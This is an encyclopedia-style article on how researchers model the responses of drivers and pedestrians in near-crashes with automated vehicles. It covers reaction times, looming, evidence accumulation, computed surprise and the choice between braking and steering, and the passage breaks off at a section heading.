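# Models of human responses to near-crashes in automated driving

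## Who interacts with whom in a near-crash, and why model it?

Models of human responses to near-crashes use equations or trained software to describe what drivers, pedestrians and cyclists do in the last seconds before a possible collision. Engineers use them to build and evaluate automated driving systems. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while switched on, and a vehicle that has one is an automated vehicle. These vehicles already carry passengers in ordinary traffic. Waymo, an American robotaxi company, had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026. Most road users that automated vehicles meet are human, and when a collision is two seconds away, the vehicle has to act on some assumption about what the human will do.

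### Conflicts, roles and interactions

A traffic conflict is a situation in which two road users will collide unless at least one of them changes course or speed. Its urgency can be measured by time to collision (TTC), which is the distance between the two divided by their closing speed. A car closing at 10 m/s on a stopped van 30 m ahead has a TTC of 3 s if neither changes speed.

A near-crash is a conflict that required a rapid evasive manoeuvre and ended without contact. *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* (Hankey, Perez and McClafferty, 2016) gives the criteria used in a large American study of everyday driving. An event qualifies if there was no contact or departure from the road, the manoeuvre was not premeditated, and someone had to evade rapidly given the time left. The one evading can be the participant's vehicle, another vehicle, a pedestrian, a cyclist or an animal.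 A conflict that left room for a gentler response falls into a milder category, so the classification of a borderline event depends on how a person watching the video judges its urgency.

Each conflict has an initiator, whose action creates it, and a responder, who has to react. *Framework for a Conflict Typology Including Contributing Factors*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, defines the initiator as the road user who first does something surprising. An action is surprising if it departs from what an accurate statistical model of the local traffic would predict, regardless of how the people involved felt. The roles are separate from legal fault. If a driver brakes hard for a child and a tailgater runs into the back of the car, the braking driver is the initiator, although the law would normally blame the tailgater. A road user can also have both roles in a chain of conflicts. If car A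 pulls out of a side road, car B brakes for A, and car C, following B, has to brake as well, then B is the responder to A and the initiator for C.

*Defining interactions* (Markkula, Madigan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes interactions from space-sharing conflicts. In a space-sharing conflict, an observer can reasonably infer that two or more road users intend to be in the same place at the same time in the near future. An interaction occurs when the prospect of such a conflict appears to influence the behaviour of at least two of them. If a pedestrian waits at the kerb while a driver passes without slowing or looking, only the pedestrian adapts, so by this definition the two do not interact.

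A near-crash therefore need not involve an interaction. For example, a pedestrian looking at a phone may step into the road and never notice the driver swerving to avoid them. If the pedestrian instead looks up half a second before the car arrives and jumps back, both people are now responding to each other, with almost no time left. An automated vehicle cannot know in advance whether the pedestrian will notice it and react.

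### The pairings

Kusano and colleagues define a conflict as involving exactly two partners and treat a pile-up as a sequence of pairs. This makes it possible to consider each of the automated vehicle's potential conflict partners in turn.

The driver behind an automated vehicle matters more than one might guess. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types in American operators' federal incident reports with that in police-reported crashes of human drivers. In rear-end crashes that involved an injury, a tow or an airbag, another vehicle ran into the automated one about eight times as often as the reverse. For human drivers the ratio is one to one. If automated vehicles cause such crashes by braking abruptly, the ratio makes them look better than they are. Jang looked for a sign of this in how often the vehicles were stationary at impact and found none, though this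 check is indirect. In a Denver crash in August 2026 that fits the pattern, a driver hit a Waymo car from behind while it was, by the company's account, yielding to a pedestrian, and police cited the driver for following too closely (Metzger, 2026, *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*). If the Waymo's braking was surprising, however, the Waymo still initiated the conflict.

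When the human driver is ahead instead, the automated vehicle is usually the one that must respond. Crossing and turning drivers have caused it relatively little trouble so far. Under Jang's main definition of driverless operation, the share of driverless vehicles' crashes in which one vehicle turns across the other's path is 0.23 to 0.46 times the corresponding share for human-driven vehicles. These shares don't measure how often crashes happen. An oncoming driver who drifts over the centre line is harder to respond to, because the two vehicles' speeds add up and shorten the TTC.

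Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists have no vehicle body to protect them. Kusano and colleagues found that, in the kind of American urban traffic that robotaxis serve, collisions between vehicles made up 74% of minor crashes, while crashes involving pedestrians, motorcyclists or fixed objects made up between half and two-thirds of serious ones. In 68% of the fatal pedestrian collisions, the car was going straight while the pedestrian was crossing.

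The last partner is the person in the driving seat, who must take over when some automated vehicles reach their limits. Driverless robotaxis have nobody in this role. This person does not compete with the vehicle for space, so the definitions of conflict and interaction above do not cover the relationship, but the outcome may depend on how quickly they take over.

### What half a second is worth

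Take a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) with a pedestrian standing in its path 25 m ahead. The TTC is 1.8 s. The car can brake at 8 m/s², which means that it needs 12.1 m to stop once the brakes bite. During any delay before that, it keeps rolling at full speed. With speed v, distance d, deceleration a and delay t, the speed at impact is

√(v² − 2a(d − vt)),

and if the quantity under the root is negative the car stops short.

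| Delay before braking | Distance rolled at full speed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 6.9 m | Stops with 6 m to spare |
| 1.0 s | 13.9 m | Hits at about 14 km/h |
| 1.5 s | 20.8 m | Hits at about 40 km/h |

The longest delay that still avoids contact is 0.93 s. With a longer delay, the impact speed rises steeply, because each extra tenth of a second leaves 1.4 m less for braking.

Suppose the pedestrian, instead of standing still as before, has just stepped into the car's path and is walking across it at 1.4 m/s. With a delay of 1 s, the car arrives after about 2.2 s. A pedestrian who keeps walking has by then covered 3 m, which is more than the car's width, and is out of its way. If the pedestrian freezes on seeing the car, the car hits them. The same braking can therefore end in a miss or an injury depending on what the pedestrian does, so the outcome cannot be calculated from the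 car's motion alone.

### Four uses of a model

On the road, an ADS predicts the possible paths of the people around it and assigns each path a probability. The planner, the part of the system that chooses the vehicle's own path, relies on this trajectory prediction. If the system predicts that the pedestrian above will walk on, the vehicle may brake too little. If it predicts that every pedestrian will step out, the vehicle will brake so often that it risks being hit from behind.

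Developers also need models for testing, where simulated agents play the human road users. The tests are unreliable if these agents drive too well. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) describes a simulation in which one car braked and another followed it under the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for car-following. With the formula's default settings, the simulated driver kept such large gaps that the pilot runs produced no contacts. The researchers had to vary the settings from timid to aggressive drivers to reproduce the short gaps found in real traffic.

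Agents trained on recorded traffic have a different weakness. In research on these agents, "human-like" means reproducing the statistics of recorded trajectories, as *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) makes explicit, rather than modelling how drivers decide. A survey, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), found no consensus on whether a realistic agent should match traffic statistics, respond plausibly to whatever the tested vehicle does, or reproduce the mechanisms behind human driving. For near-crashes, plausible responses seem to matter most, since an automated vehicle may do things in an emergency that no human in the recordings had to react to.

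A model can also be used to compare an automated car's response with a human driver's. On 23 January 2026, a child ran out from behind a tall SUV in Santa Monica, California, and a Waymo car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the company's model predicted that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The event itself doesn't show what a human driver would have done, so the comparison depends on the accuracy of this reference driver model.

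Finally, handover designers need to know how long people need to look up, grasp the situation and act, especially the slowest people. Using driver models to evaluate safety systems predates automated vehicles. *Driver behavior models for evaluating automotive active safety* (Markkula, 2015) fitted several steering models to the behaviour of truck drivers in a moving-base simulator, then ran the best of them with and without electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to keep a truck from skidding. In severe skids, the system cut the maximum slip angle by 73% on average. It made almost no difference where the simulated drivers coped well by themselves, so its benefit depended on the driver.

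### Where the data come from

Near-crashes are hard to study because an individual driver rarely has one that turns into a crash. Markkula put the American rate at one police-reported injury crash per 3 million km driven. Researchers use four main methods to deal with this rarity, and each leaves something out.

Naturalistic driving studies record volunteers' everyday driving with cameras and sensors over months or years. SHRP2 (the second Strategic Highway Research Program), described by Hankey and colleagues, followed about 3,400 drivers at six American sites between 2010 and 2013. Four cameras filmed the driver's face, the driver's hands and the road ahead and behind, and other equipment recorded speed, braking and forward radar data. Algorithms searched 5,512,900 trip files for signs of a crash or near-crash, such as deceleration of 0.65 g or more. Analysts then checked the candidates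 on video and identified 1,549 crashes and 2,705 near-crashes.

This is the best available view of what a driver was doing before an emergency, but the search is biased. Most of its triggers respond to violent movement of the participant's own car, so it will tend to miss near-crashes in which only the other party swerved. Many of the crashes are also minor, since the lowest category includes a tyre clipping a kerb.

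It is unclear whether near-crashes can stand in for serious crashes. Kusano and colleagues reviewed SHRP2 videos of near-crashes that pedestrians had initiated. In 24% of these near-crashes, one vehicle slowed, the pedestrian took this as an invitation to cross, and the slowing vehicle hid the pedestrian from a second vehicle travelling the same way. The same pattern made up about 1% of police-reported crashes. The researchers could not tell whether people usually escape from this situation or police reports fail to record it.

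Driving simulators let an experimenter stage the same emergency for every participant and change one thing at a time. But participants are in no danger, and after the first emergency they will be watching for another.

Crash reconstruction uses police reports, photographs, witness statements and, if the car had one, the event data recorder. It covers fatal crashes, which studies of volunteer drivers rarely capture. It can often determine speeds and positions, but seldom where a driver was looking.

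Fleet logs are the newest source. Waymo's driverless mileage is more than four times SHRP2's almost 50 million miles, and the sensors track people on every side of the vehicle, though they cannot film the face of the driver behind. Outsiders often have to rely on the operators' own incident reports, and how these are worded can affect the analysis. Jang used a language model to classify which vehicle struck the other, based on the report narratives. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact areas indicated that the automated vehicle was the striking one, but the language model's classification matched in only 7 of them.

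### Replaying a crash with a different driver

Counterfactual simulation replays a recorded event with one party's behaviour replaced by a model, to see what would have happened. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) applied it to fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm, which did not know who the work was for, reconstructed the movements of those involved. The researchers identified the initiator and the responder in each of 72 crashes, then put Waymo's software in each role in turn.

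Timing is awkward because a car that keeps to the speed limit reaches the junction later than the speeding driver it replaces, and would avoid the crash just by arriving late. The researchers therefore extended the original vehicle's path as though the other party did not exist, and timed the replacement so that the two would still meet if neither reacted. They let the software drive from far enough back that the other party was out of sensor range at the start.

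It avoided all 52 crashes when it took the initiator's place, which is unsurprising because it stops at red lights and stays in its lane. The 39 runs in the responder's place are more informative. It prevented 82% of those collisions and made another 10% less severe. It made no difference in the remaining 8%, in all of which another vehicle hit it from behind. The company was testing its own product, and each result rests on a single reconstruction that doesn't allow for error in the estimated speeds.

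The other party in these simulations never reacts. Scanlon and colleagues call this conservative, because real drivers often brake or steer before an impact. That is true as long as the reaction helps, but a driver can also make matters worse by swerving into the gap the automated vehicle has chosen, and these simulations cannot produce that case.

*Fractional Collisions* (Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues, 2025), written at the automated-driving company Nuro, presents a method for estimating how likely a collision was in an event that ended without contact. The method starts from fleet logs or naturalistic recordings, locates the point at which the responder reacts, and represents the human's expected behaviour as a set of alternative paths, each with a probability. The estimate therefore depends on the model of the human response, including when that response starts.

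## When do drivers start to respond?

The simplest model of when a response starts is a fixed reaction time. The best-known values come from Green's 2000 review, which groups braking responses by how much the driver expected the event. Drivers take 0.70 to 0.75 s to brake for an event they expect, 1.25 s for one that is unexpected but common, such as brake lights coming on ahead, and 1.5 s for a surprise, such as someone suddenly entering the car's path. In the earlier example of a car at 50 km/h with a pedestrian 25 m ahead, a driver who needs 0.75 s stops in time, while one who needs 1.25 s hits the pedestrian at about 30 km/h.

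### Why a fixed reaction time fails

In the same year, Summala objected that drivers can brake within a second of a highly unexpected event if the situation is urgent enough, as *A farewell to brake reaction times?* (Markkula, Engström and colleagues, 2016) recounts. Later experiments support this. *Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues) cites a meta-analysis of experiments in which the car ahead brakes. Average response times ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 s, and the time gap between the two cars when the leader began to brake, which the experimenters had set, accounted for 88% of the variation.

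A reaction time also needs a starting point, and ordinary traffic often has none. In a laboratory, the experimenter can tell participants to press the pedal when a light comes on. But when two cars approach a red traffic light, the driver behind expects the car in front to brake and may be slowing down before its brake lights come on. Similarly, when a car on a side road should give way but keeps coming at a constant speed, the driver on the main road may have had it in view for several seconds before it becomes a threat, and its motion doesn't change at that moment.

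### Looming

One thing that does change throughout an approach is the size of the other vehicle's image on the driver's retina. A vehicle of width w at distance d fills a visual angle of

θ = 2 arctan(w / 2d).

If the gap closes at speed v, the angle grows at the rate

θ̇ = wv / (d² + w²/4) ≈ wv / d².

This rate is the looming. Dividing the angle by its rate of change gives τ (tau):

τ = θ / θ̇ ≈ d / v.

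At a constant closing speed, τ is almost exactly the TTC. A driver could therefore judge the time left from the image alone, without knowing the other vehicle's width, distance or speed. Researchers often use the inverse, 1/τ, because it rises as a collision gets closer. The table shows an example in which a driver closes at 10 m/s on a car 1.8 m wide.

| Distance | TTC | Visual angle θ | Looming θ̇ | 1/τ |
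|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 10 s | 0.018 rad | 0.0018 rad/s | 0.10 s⁻¹ |
| 40 m | 4 s | 0.045 rad | 0.011 rad/s | 0.25 s⁻¹ |
| 30 m | 3 s | 0.060 rad | 0.020 rad/s | 0.33 s⁻¹ |
| 20 m | 2 s | 0.090 rad | 0.045 rad/s | 0.50 s⁻¹ |

In controlled tests, people who expect an object to loom can detect the looming from about 0.003 rad/s. Markkula and colleagues cite a suggestion that the threshold may be as high as 0.02 or 0.03 rad/s for unexpected threats in real traffic. At 100 m, the looming is 0.0018 rad/s, below all of these values, so the driver can see the car but not that the gap is closing. At 40 m, it is 0.011 rad/s, well above the laboratory threshold but only about half the lower figure for unexpected threats. An observer watching for the gap to close would notice at 77 m, with 7.7 s left, but a driver who suspects nothing might not notice until 30 m, with 3 s left.

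Higher speeds make this worse. If the same car has stopped on a motorway and the driver approaches at 30 m/s, looming reaches 0.02 rad/s only when the car is 52 m away. Stopping at 8 m/s² takes 56 m, so a driver who waits for that much looming will hit the car even if they then brake immediately.

### Braking in real rear-end emergencies

Markkula and colleagues examined 116 crashes and 241 near-crashes in which a driver closed on the vehicle ahead. Of these events, 257 came from SHRP2 and the other 100 from cameras in commercial fleets, including trucks and buses. Analysts had marked where each driver was looking and measured the width of the vehicle ahead in the video. The researchers calculated 1/τ from that width. To find when braking began, they fitted the deceleration records with a constant level, a straight ramp and another constant level, and took the start of the ramp as brake onset.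 The fit was good in 282 of the 301 events on which they tried it.

Braking tended to begin soon after 1/τ passed 0.2 s⁻¹, which corresponds to a TTC of 5 s. In 142 events, the driver was looking away when 1/τ passed this value. All but one of these drivers braked within a second of looking back, after 0.42 s on average, and generally sooner in more urgent situations. In another 122 events, the driver was watching the road at that point. Of these drivers, 66% braked within the following second, 16% had already braked and 18% took longer.

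The lead vehicle's brake lights explain little of this timing. They were on throughout 59% of the events and off throughout 7%. In the remaining 34%, the driver usually braked more than a second after the lights came on, and sometimes five or six seconds after. Markkula and colleagues therefore suggest that the looming may still be too weak to act on during much of the classic 1.5 s response time, and that drivers respond fairly quickly once it has grown.

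Collections of crashes and near-crashes leave out drivers who brake early and gently, so these data may include only the late responders. Markkula and colleagues accept that this may distort the distributions to some extent. But it would explain only why few drivers braked before the 0.2 s⁻¹ mark, not why so many braked just after it. They also used the pattern to predict average response times in four simulator experiments, where early responders stay in the sample, and it accounted for 73% of the variance. This is good evidence that urgency affects when drivers respond outside the selected events, although four averages are not enough to determine the exact level of urgency at which they do so.

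Researchers have since tested other models against this pattern. *Kinematics-dependent brake response in naturalistic rear-end emergencies emerges from cognitive behavior model* tests a cognitive model called driveBOT. In *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), removing the looming threshold from a broader driver model made its brake response times inaccurate when it was following another vehicle.

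### From a threshold to accumulated evidence

A model driver who brakes as soon as 1/τ reaches 0.2 s⁻¹ would get the average roughly right. Such a threshold does not explain why attentive drivers vary so much, or why drivers who look back late respond faster in more urgent situations. Evidence accumulation models can explain both. They assume that noisy evidence builds up over time and triggers an action when it reaches a threshold. Svärd, Markkula and colleagues (2017), in *A quantitative driver model of pre-crash brake onset and control*, write this for braking as

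dA/dt = K ε(t) − M + n(t).

A is the activity, the evidence accumulated so far. The prediction error ε(t) is the difference between the looming the driver sees, measured here as 1/τ, and the looming the driver expects. K is a gain that sets how strongly the error drives the activity. M stands for all other evidence for and against braking, such as brake lights or a turn signal. The noise n(t) varies randomly around zero, so the same situation can produce different response times. When A reaches 1, the model driver adjusts the brake and A drops back to 0.7.

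Svärd and colleagues set K to 3 and M to 0.3 by hand. With these values and no noise, evidence builds only while the error exceeds 0.1 s⁻¹, which means a TTC below 10 s for a driver who expects no looming. If A starts at 0.7 and 1/τ stays constant, the activity reaches the threshold after 1 s at 0.2 s⁻¹, 0.25 s at 0.5 s⁻¹, and 0.11 s at 1 s⁻¹. The equation therefore gives shorter response times in more urgent situations, without a separate reaction time for each situation. Weak looming also leaves more time for noise to speed up or delay the response, so response times vary more when the situation develops slowly.

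Each brake adjustment is proportional to the prediction error at that moment, and the pedal takes half a second to reach its new position. The model then predicts that the looming will fade over the next few seconds. If it fades as predicted, the error stays near zero and the braking doesn't change. If the vehicle ahead is still braking, the looming exceeds the prediction, evidence builds again and the simulated driver presses harder.

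Expectations can also delay the first response. A driver approaching a car that is waiting at a traffic light may accept a lot of looming if the light is about to turn green. The error stays small until the car fails to move off, and by then the driver is close. Svärd and colleagues include a term for such expectations but do not work out how to set it for different situations. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) takes a related approach without modelling expectations. It runs a fitted model of human car-following from the vehicle's recorded state one second earlier, then measures how far the actual looming exceeds the looming that the model's response would have produced.

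In *Knowing When to Move*, Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026) reviewed 28 publications that apply accumulation models to traffic. Seven of these compared accumulation with a fixed perceptual threshold. Five favoured accumulation, one favoured the threshold, and one had mixed findings. The five provide less independent support than their number suggests, because two use the same data and the other three share an author, who also co-wrote the review. In one of the five, accumulation fitted brake timing better than a looming threshold did, but a statistical regression fitted it better still.

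The same review found no agreement on how much brake lights contribute. One braking model gives them a large weight, though this barely improves its fit, and a closely related model gives them none. Brake lights and looming often begin together, so an experiment would have to separate them to measure the effect of brake lights.

### Glances away from the road

An accumulation model needs a rule for what happens when the driver looks away. Svärd and colleagues first assumed that no evidence accumulates during that time. They ran their model in 26 scenarios from Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, in which a car approaches a stationary, slower or braking vehicle. Because a fully attentive model driver had very few collisions, they added glances away from the road, with durations drawn from SHRP2, and timed them so that the driver was looking away when 1/τ reached 0.2 s⁻¹.

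In the simulated crashes, the model driver braked sooner after looking back at the road when the situation was more urgent, much as real drivers did in the SHRP2 crashes. In the near-crashes, the model driver braked later than real drivers, especially when the situation was less urgent. The researchers suspected that real drivers pick up some looming from the corner of the eye, so they already have part of the evidence when they look back.

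A later version of the model supports this. *Computational modeling of driver pre-crash brake response, with and without off-road glances* (Svärd, Markkula and colleagues, 2021) extended the model to include glances away from the road and fitted it to real crashes and near-crashes. According to Bontje and colleagues, the model fit better when looming kept accumulating, at a reduced weight, while the driver looked away. No other publication in their review had tested the idea.

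Peripheral vision has limits, however. In a simulator experiment described in *Computational driver behavior models for vehicle safety applications* (Svärd, 2023), the vehicle ahead braked critically while drivers were looking elsewhere. Drivers who were looking farther to the side looked back just as soon, but they braked later and missed the event more often. It seems that what drivers see at the edge of their vision can make them look back at the road but contributes less to their decision to brake. In a separate analysis of cars drifting out of their lane, drivers often began to steer back while still looking away from the road.

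### Responding to surprise

Looming works for vehicles approaching from ahead or behind, but it doesn't define the threat from a car entering from a side road. Engström and colleagues extend the braking model's prediction error to any observation that differs from what a road user expects. They describe the response as belief updating, in which a belief is a set of probabilities and need not be conscious.

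A driver following a car that slows to turn into a side street initially expects it to complete the turn and lets the gap shrink. The car ahead looms considerably, but the driver has allowed for this and has no reason to brake.

Halfway through the turn, the lead car brakes hard and stops. Reaction time starts at the first sign of this that the following driver can see, which is the onset of surprising evidence. Measuring from when the brake lights first came on would include several seconds in which the driver was deliberately closing the gap.

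As more evidence arrives, the driver's belief shifts from "it will clear the lane" to "it is in my way". The shift is faster if the car stops abruptly than if it rolls gradually to a halt. When the new belief is strong enough, the driver brakes or steers. A lower threshold for acting gives faster responses but also more needless ones.

This account fits something Markkula and colleagues noticed in their videos but did not measure. The drivers who braked very late while watching the road had often faced something very unexpected, such as a vehicle that signalled to leave the motorway and then stopped in the lane.

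To turn the framework into a usable model, Engström and colleagues had people mark two moments in SHRP2 videos. The first, T1, is the onset of surprising evidence. The second, T2, stands for the point at which the driver should be certain of the conflict. For rear-end conflicts they set it where looming reaches 0.05 rad/s. The time between the two is the ramp-up time. They then fitted a straight line:

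response time = 0.63 s + 0.47 × ramp-up time.

The predicted response time is 0.63 s if the conflict becomes obvious at once and 1.57 s if it takes 2 s to become obvious. The response time runs until the vehicle starts to slow or swerve, so it includes the time taken to move the foot to the pedal.

The line was fitted to 36 events. The researchers drew 4 crashes and 100 near-crashes at random from those that met their criteria, examined 60 of them, and dropped events with no response, missing looming data, a sleepy driver or eyes off the road. These exclusions make sense because they wanted a benchmark for attentive drivers, but they leave at most three crashes. The correlation between ramp-up time and response time was 0.55, so ramp-up time explains about 30% of the variation in response time between events.

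The model does better on averages. Engström and colleagues applied it to the four simulator experiments Markkula and colleagues had used, counting only each participant's first, truly surprising event.

| Time gap when the leader brakes | Leader's deceleration | Ramp-up time | Average response time | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 s | 0.60 g | 0.7 s | 1.04 s | 0.94 s |
| 1.5 s | 0.51 g | 2.6 s | 2.18 s | 1.87 s |
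| 1.5 s (truck drivers) | 0.35 g | 2.9 s | 1.82 s | 2.02 s |
| 2.5 s | 0.55 g | 3.6 s | 3.16 s | 2.36 s |

They report that the model explains 62% of the variance between these averages. Three of the four ramp-up times are longer than the 2.2 s maximum in the SHRP2 events, and the model's error is largest for the longest one. Green's fixed 1.25 s would miss the average for that ramp-up time by 1.9 s.

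### Does the onset depend on who marks it?

This may not solve the problem, because response time is now measured from the first surprising evidence, and a person watching a video decides what is surprising.

Engström and colleagues wrote rules to limit this freedom. Brake lights count as surprising if the road ahead is clear, but not if the driver can see a queue or a junction. Deceleration above 3 m/s² counts as surprising because it is unusually hard. Two people marked each event and discussed any disagreement of 0.3 s or more. They still had to use some judgement, including about when the driver began to respond, because SHRP2 has no reliable pedal data.

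The effect of a marking error is easy to calculate. Adding T1 to both sides of the fitted line gives the predicted moment of braking:

0.63 s + 0.53 × T1 + 0.47 × T2.

If an annotator marks T1 0.3 s too early, the predicted braking moves by only 0.16 s, or 2.2 m of travel at 50 km/h. Whether the annotator counts a brake light as surprising at all matters more. If one annotator marks T1 at the brake light and another at a hard deceleration 2 s later, their predictions differ by about 1.1 s.

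Marking errors can also make the fit look better than it is. Both the ramp-up time and the response time start at T1, so an early mark lengthens both and a late mark shortens both. This creates some correlation even if the two times are unrelated. The simulator experiments best address this concern, because the experimenters decided when the leader braked and the researchers calculated T2 from the recorded motion. Response times still rose with ramp-up time, apart from one reversal between the car drivers and the truck drivers. But a leader that brakes without warning on a clear road is the easiest case to mark, so the experiments provide little evidence about the car that stops halfway through a turn.

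Algorithms can replace part of the judgement. *Automated Brake Onset Detection in Naturalistic Driving Data*, by Liu, Engström and Markkula, describes how to find the end of the interval, when braking starts, in large data sets that lack pedal signals. Finding the start of the interval automatically is harder because it requires a model of what the driver expected.

### Computing surprise from a learned predictor

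*Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström, 2023) measures surprise by comparing what a road user does now with what a machine-learned trajectory predictor forecast a second or two earlier. The predictor gives a bell-shaped spread of positions around each path it predicts, and the spread widens with time.

The standard measure is surprisal, −log P(x), where P(x) is the probability that the predictor gave to the observed position x. It has two drawbacks. Even the most likely outcome gets a value above zero. Position is also continuous, so one has to divide the road into cells to obtain probabilities, and the result depends on the size of the cells. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues instead propose residual information,

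log(P_max / P(x)),

where P_max belongs to the most likely position. This is zero when the expected happens, and the cell size cancels out.

For a single bell-shaped prediction with standard deviation σ, a car at a distance y from its most likely position has a residual information of y²/(2σ²). A car 1 m to the side of that position has a value of 5.6 if σ is 0.3 m, but only 0.5 if σ is 1 m. The same deviation is therefore much more surprising when the prediction was confident.

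Other measures compare two predictions about the same future moment, one made earlier and one made now. One of these, Bayesian surprise, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. These measures can react sooner, because hard braking changes a car's predicted position before it has much effect on its current one. But Bayesian surprise also rises when new information merely confirms one of the expected outcomes. For example, if a car has been driving with its turn signal on, people would not be surprised to see it change lanes or to discover that the driver forgot to switch the signal off. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues therefore designed a measure called Antithesis, which counts only outcomes that were unlikely before and have become more likely.

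They demonstrated the measures on two recorded events, a sudden cut-in and an abrupt stop during a right turn. The result depends on how far back the earlier prediction was made. With Antithesis, a longer interval gave higher peaks that began earlier. The modeller chooses this interval, so the modeller's judgement replaces some of the annotator's. The measures also need to filter out irrelevant surprises, because a car stopping on a parallel road may be surprising but give the driver no reason to brake.

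Engström and colleagues combine computed surprise with accumulation:

dA/dt = k s(t) + λ A(t) + n(t).

Here s(t) is the surprisal, k is a gain, n(t) is noise, and λ makes older evidence leak away. The driver responds when the activity A reaches a threshold of 1. In their simulation of a cut-in, surprisal stays near zero while the other car keeps to its lane. It rises as the car moves into the driver's lane, and A then climbs to the threshold.

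The accumulator is only a demonstration so far. Engström and colleagues fitted it to response times that their straight-line model had generated, so any annotation errors carry over to it. Fitting it directly to human emergencies would require recordings of both where the driver was looking and where everyone nearby was. SHRP2 records the driver's gaze but not the precise positions of surrounding traffic, which the predictor needs as input.

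## How do drivers choose between braking and steering?

The timing of a response determines how much room a driver has left to avoid a crash. Whether that room is enough depends on the driver's choice to brake, steer, accelerate, or do several of these in turn.

### How speed changes the options

Suppose a stationary obstacle blocks the lane. A car travelling at speed v that decelerates at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so the driver must start braking at a TTC of at least v/(2a). Steering round the obstacle means moving sideways by some width w, which takes a time of √(2w/a_y) at a constant lateral acceleration a_y, regardless of speed. The table assumes a = 8 m/s², a_y = 6 m/s² and w = 2 m.

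| Speed | Latest TTC for braking | Latest TTC for steering |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0.52 s | 0.82 s |
| 50 km/h | 0.87 s | 0.82 s |
| 70 km/h | 1.22 s | 0.82 s |
| 100 km/h | 1.74 s | 0.82 s |

Below about 47 km/h, a driver can start braking later than steering and still avoid the crash, while the reverse is true at higher speeds. These times are slightly optimistic, because tyre forces take a moment to build up and a swerving car has to straighten again. *Looking for an out* (Johnson, Engström and colleagues, 2025) cites a fuller analysis from 2014 with the same pattern. Braking and steering together allows the latest start of all, according to the survey *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023).

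If the obstacle is a car moving steadily in the same direction, the v in the braking formula is the closing speed. A driver doing 100 km/h who comes up behind a car doing 80 km/h needs to lose only 20 km/h and can start braking as late as 0.35 s before contact, while steering still takes 0.82 s. Braking's advantage shrinks if the car ahead brakes hard. *Multi-level decision framework collision avoidance algorithm in emergency scenarios* (Chen, 2023) simulates a car travelling at 25 m/s, 26 m behind another at 16.7 m/s that makes an emergency stop. The algorithm calculates that braking would need 42.3 m, so it steers.

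*A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) describes a 1995 simulator experiment in which a rock appeared 49 m ahead of drivers travelling at 89 km/h. Stopping from that speed at 8 m/s² takes 38 m, which leaves 0.44 s to react. Among drivers who had no warning, nobody who only braked avoided the rock. Steering alone was the most common choice, and steering combined with braking was the most successful. But the rock was small and the other lane was empty, so steering around it was unusually easy.

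### A car pulls out from the side

Another vehicle is harder to steer around because it may move. In *Emergency Maneuver Experimentation Using a Driving Simulator*, Lechner and Malaterre (1991) surprised 49 drivers with a car that had been waiting at a stop sign on their right. The car pulled out when the drivers were 2.0, 2.4 or 2.8 s away at their current speed, then stopped across their lane. About 80% of the drivers hit it.

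Most drivers braked, although many of them could not have stopped in time. They were driving at 90 to 100 km/h and took about 1 s to reach the brake. At 95 km/h, a driver who then brakes at 8 m/s² needs a TTC of 2.65 s to stop in time, so braking alone could work only in the mildest variant. When drivers had less time, more of them steered left, usually without braking, to pass in front of the other car in the direction it was moving. When they had more time, they only braked, or braked and then steered right to pass behind it. Lechner and Malaterre judged that more swerving would have prevented more of the collisions, and that faster reactions would have helped little.

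Weber (2015), in *Standardreaktionen in kritischen Fahrsituationen*, found much the same with people driving a real car on a closed site while a headset showed them virtual traffic. They approached at 70 km/h, and this time the crossing car did not stop. When drivers had less time, fewer of them only braked and more swerved, mostly in front of the other car. They steered behind it only if they had braked first. In a related experiment with 64 participants, Weber and Färber (2015), in *Driver Reactions in Critical Crossing Situations*, found that steering in front of the crossing car, which they call "swerving into danger", also became more likely as time ran short. Johnson and colleagues report that in this line of research the shift happens between roughly 2 and 4 s, with drivers braking or steering behind the other car at around 4 s and steering in front of it below 2 s.

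Two other simulator studies reviewed by Johnson and colleagues show that the pattern shifts easily. Hu and Li (2017) varied which car would reach the junction first. When the other car came from the right, drivers showed the usual pattern of steering in front of it unless it was going to arrive first. When it came from the left, steering behind it was more common (60% against 35%), possibly because it first came into view farther to the side.

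Li, Rakotonirainy and Yan (2019) compared drivers' responses to three emergencies. When a car pulled out from the right with 5 s to go, every participant only braked. When a pedestrian stepped out from the right, some participants only braked and others braked and swerved left, in the direction the pedestrian was walking. When an oncoming car turned across the participant's lane from left to right, 51% only braked, 16% braked and steered right, and 33% braked and steered left, behind the car. All of those who steered left avoided a crash, while the others typically crashed. Those who steered left started steering later, after 3.38 s on average, compared with 1.41 s for those who steered right.

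In most of these results, drivers prefer to brake first. In Malaterre's *What Does a Driver in Emergency Situation* (1989), participants defended this as a two-stage strategy of braking, then swerving if necessary. This makes sense when the other car's next move is unclear, because braking gives the driver more time, while swerving commits them to one side. Weber also cites a review of eleven studies whose author suspected other reasons, including that drivers don't know the alternatives or would rather accept the collision in front of them than risk a different one.

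### Why drivers brake behind another car

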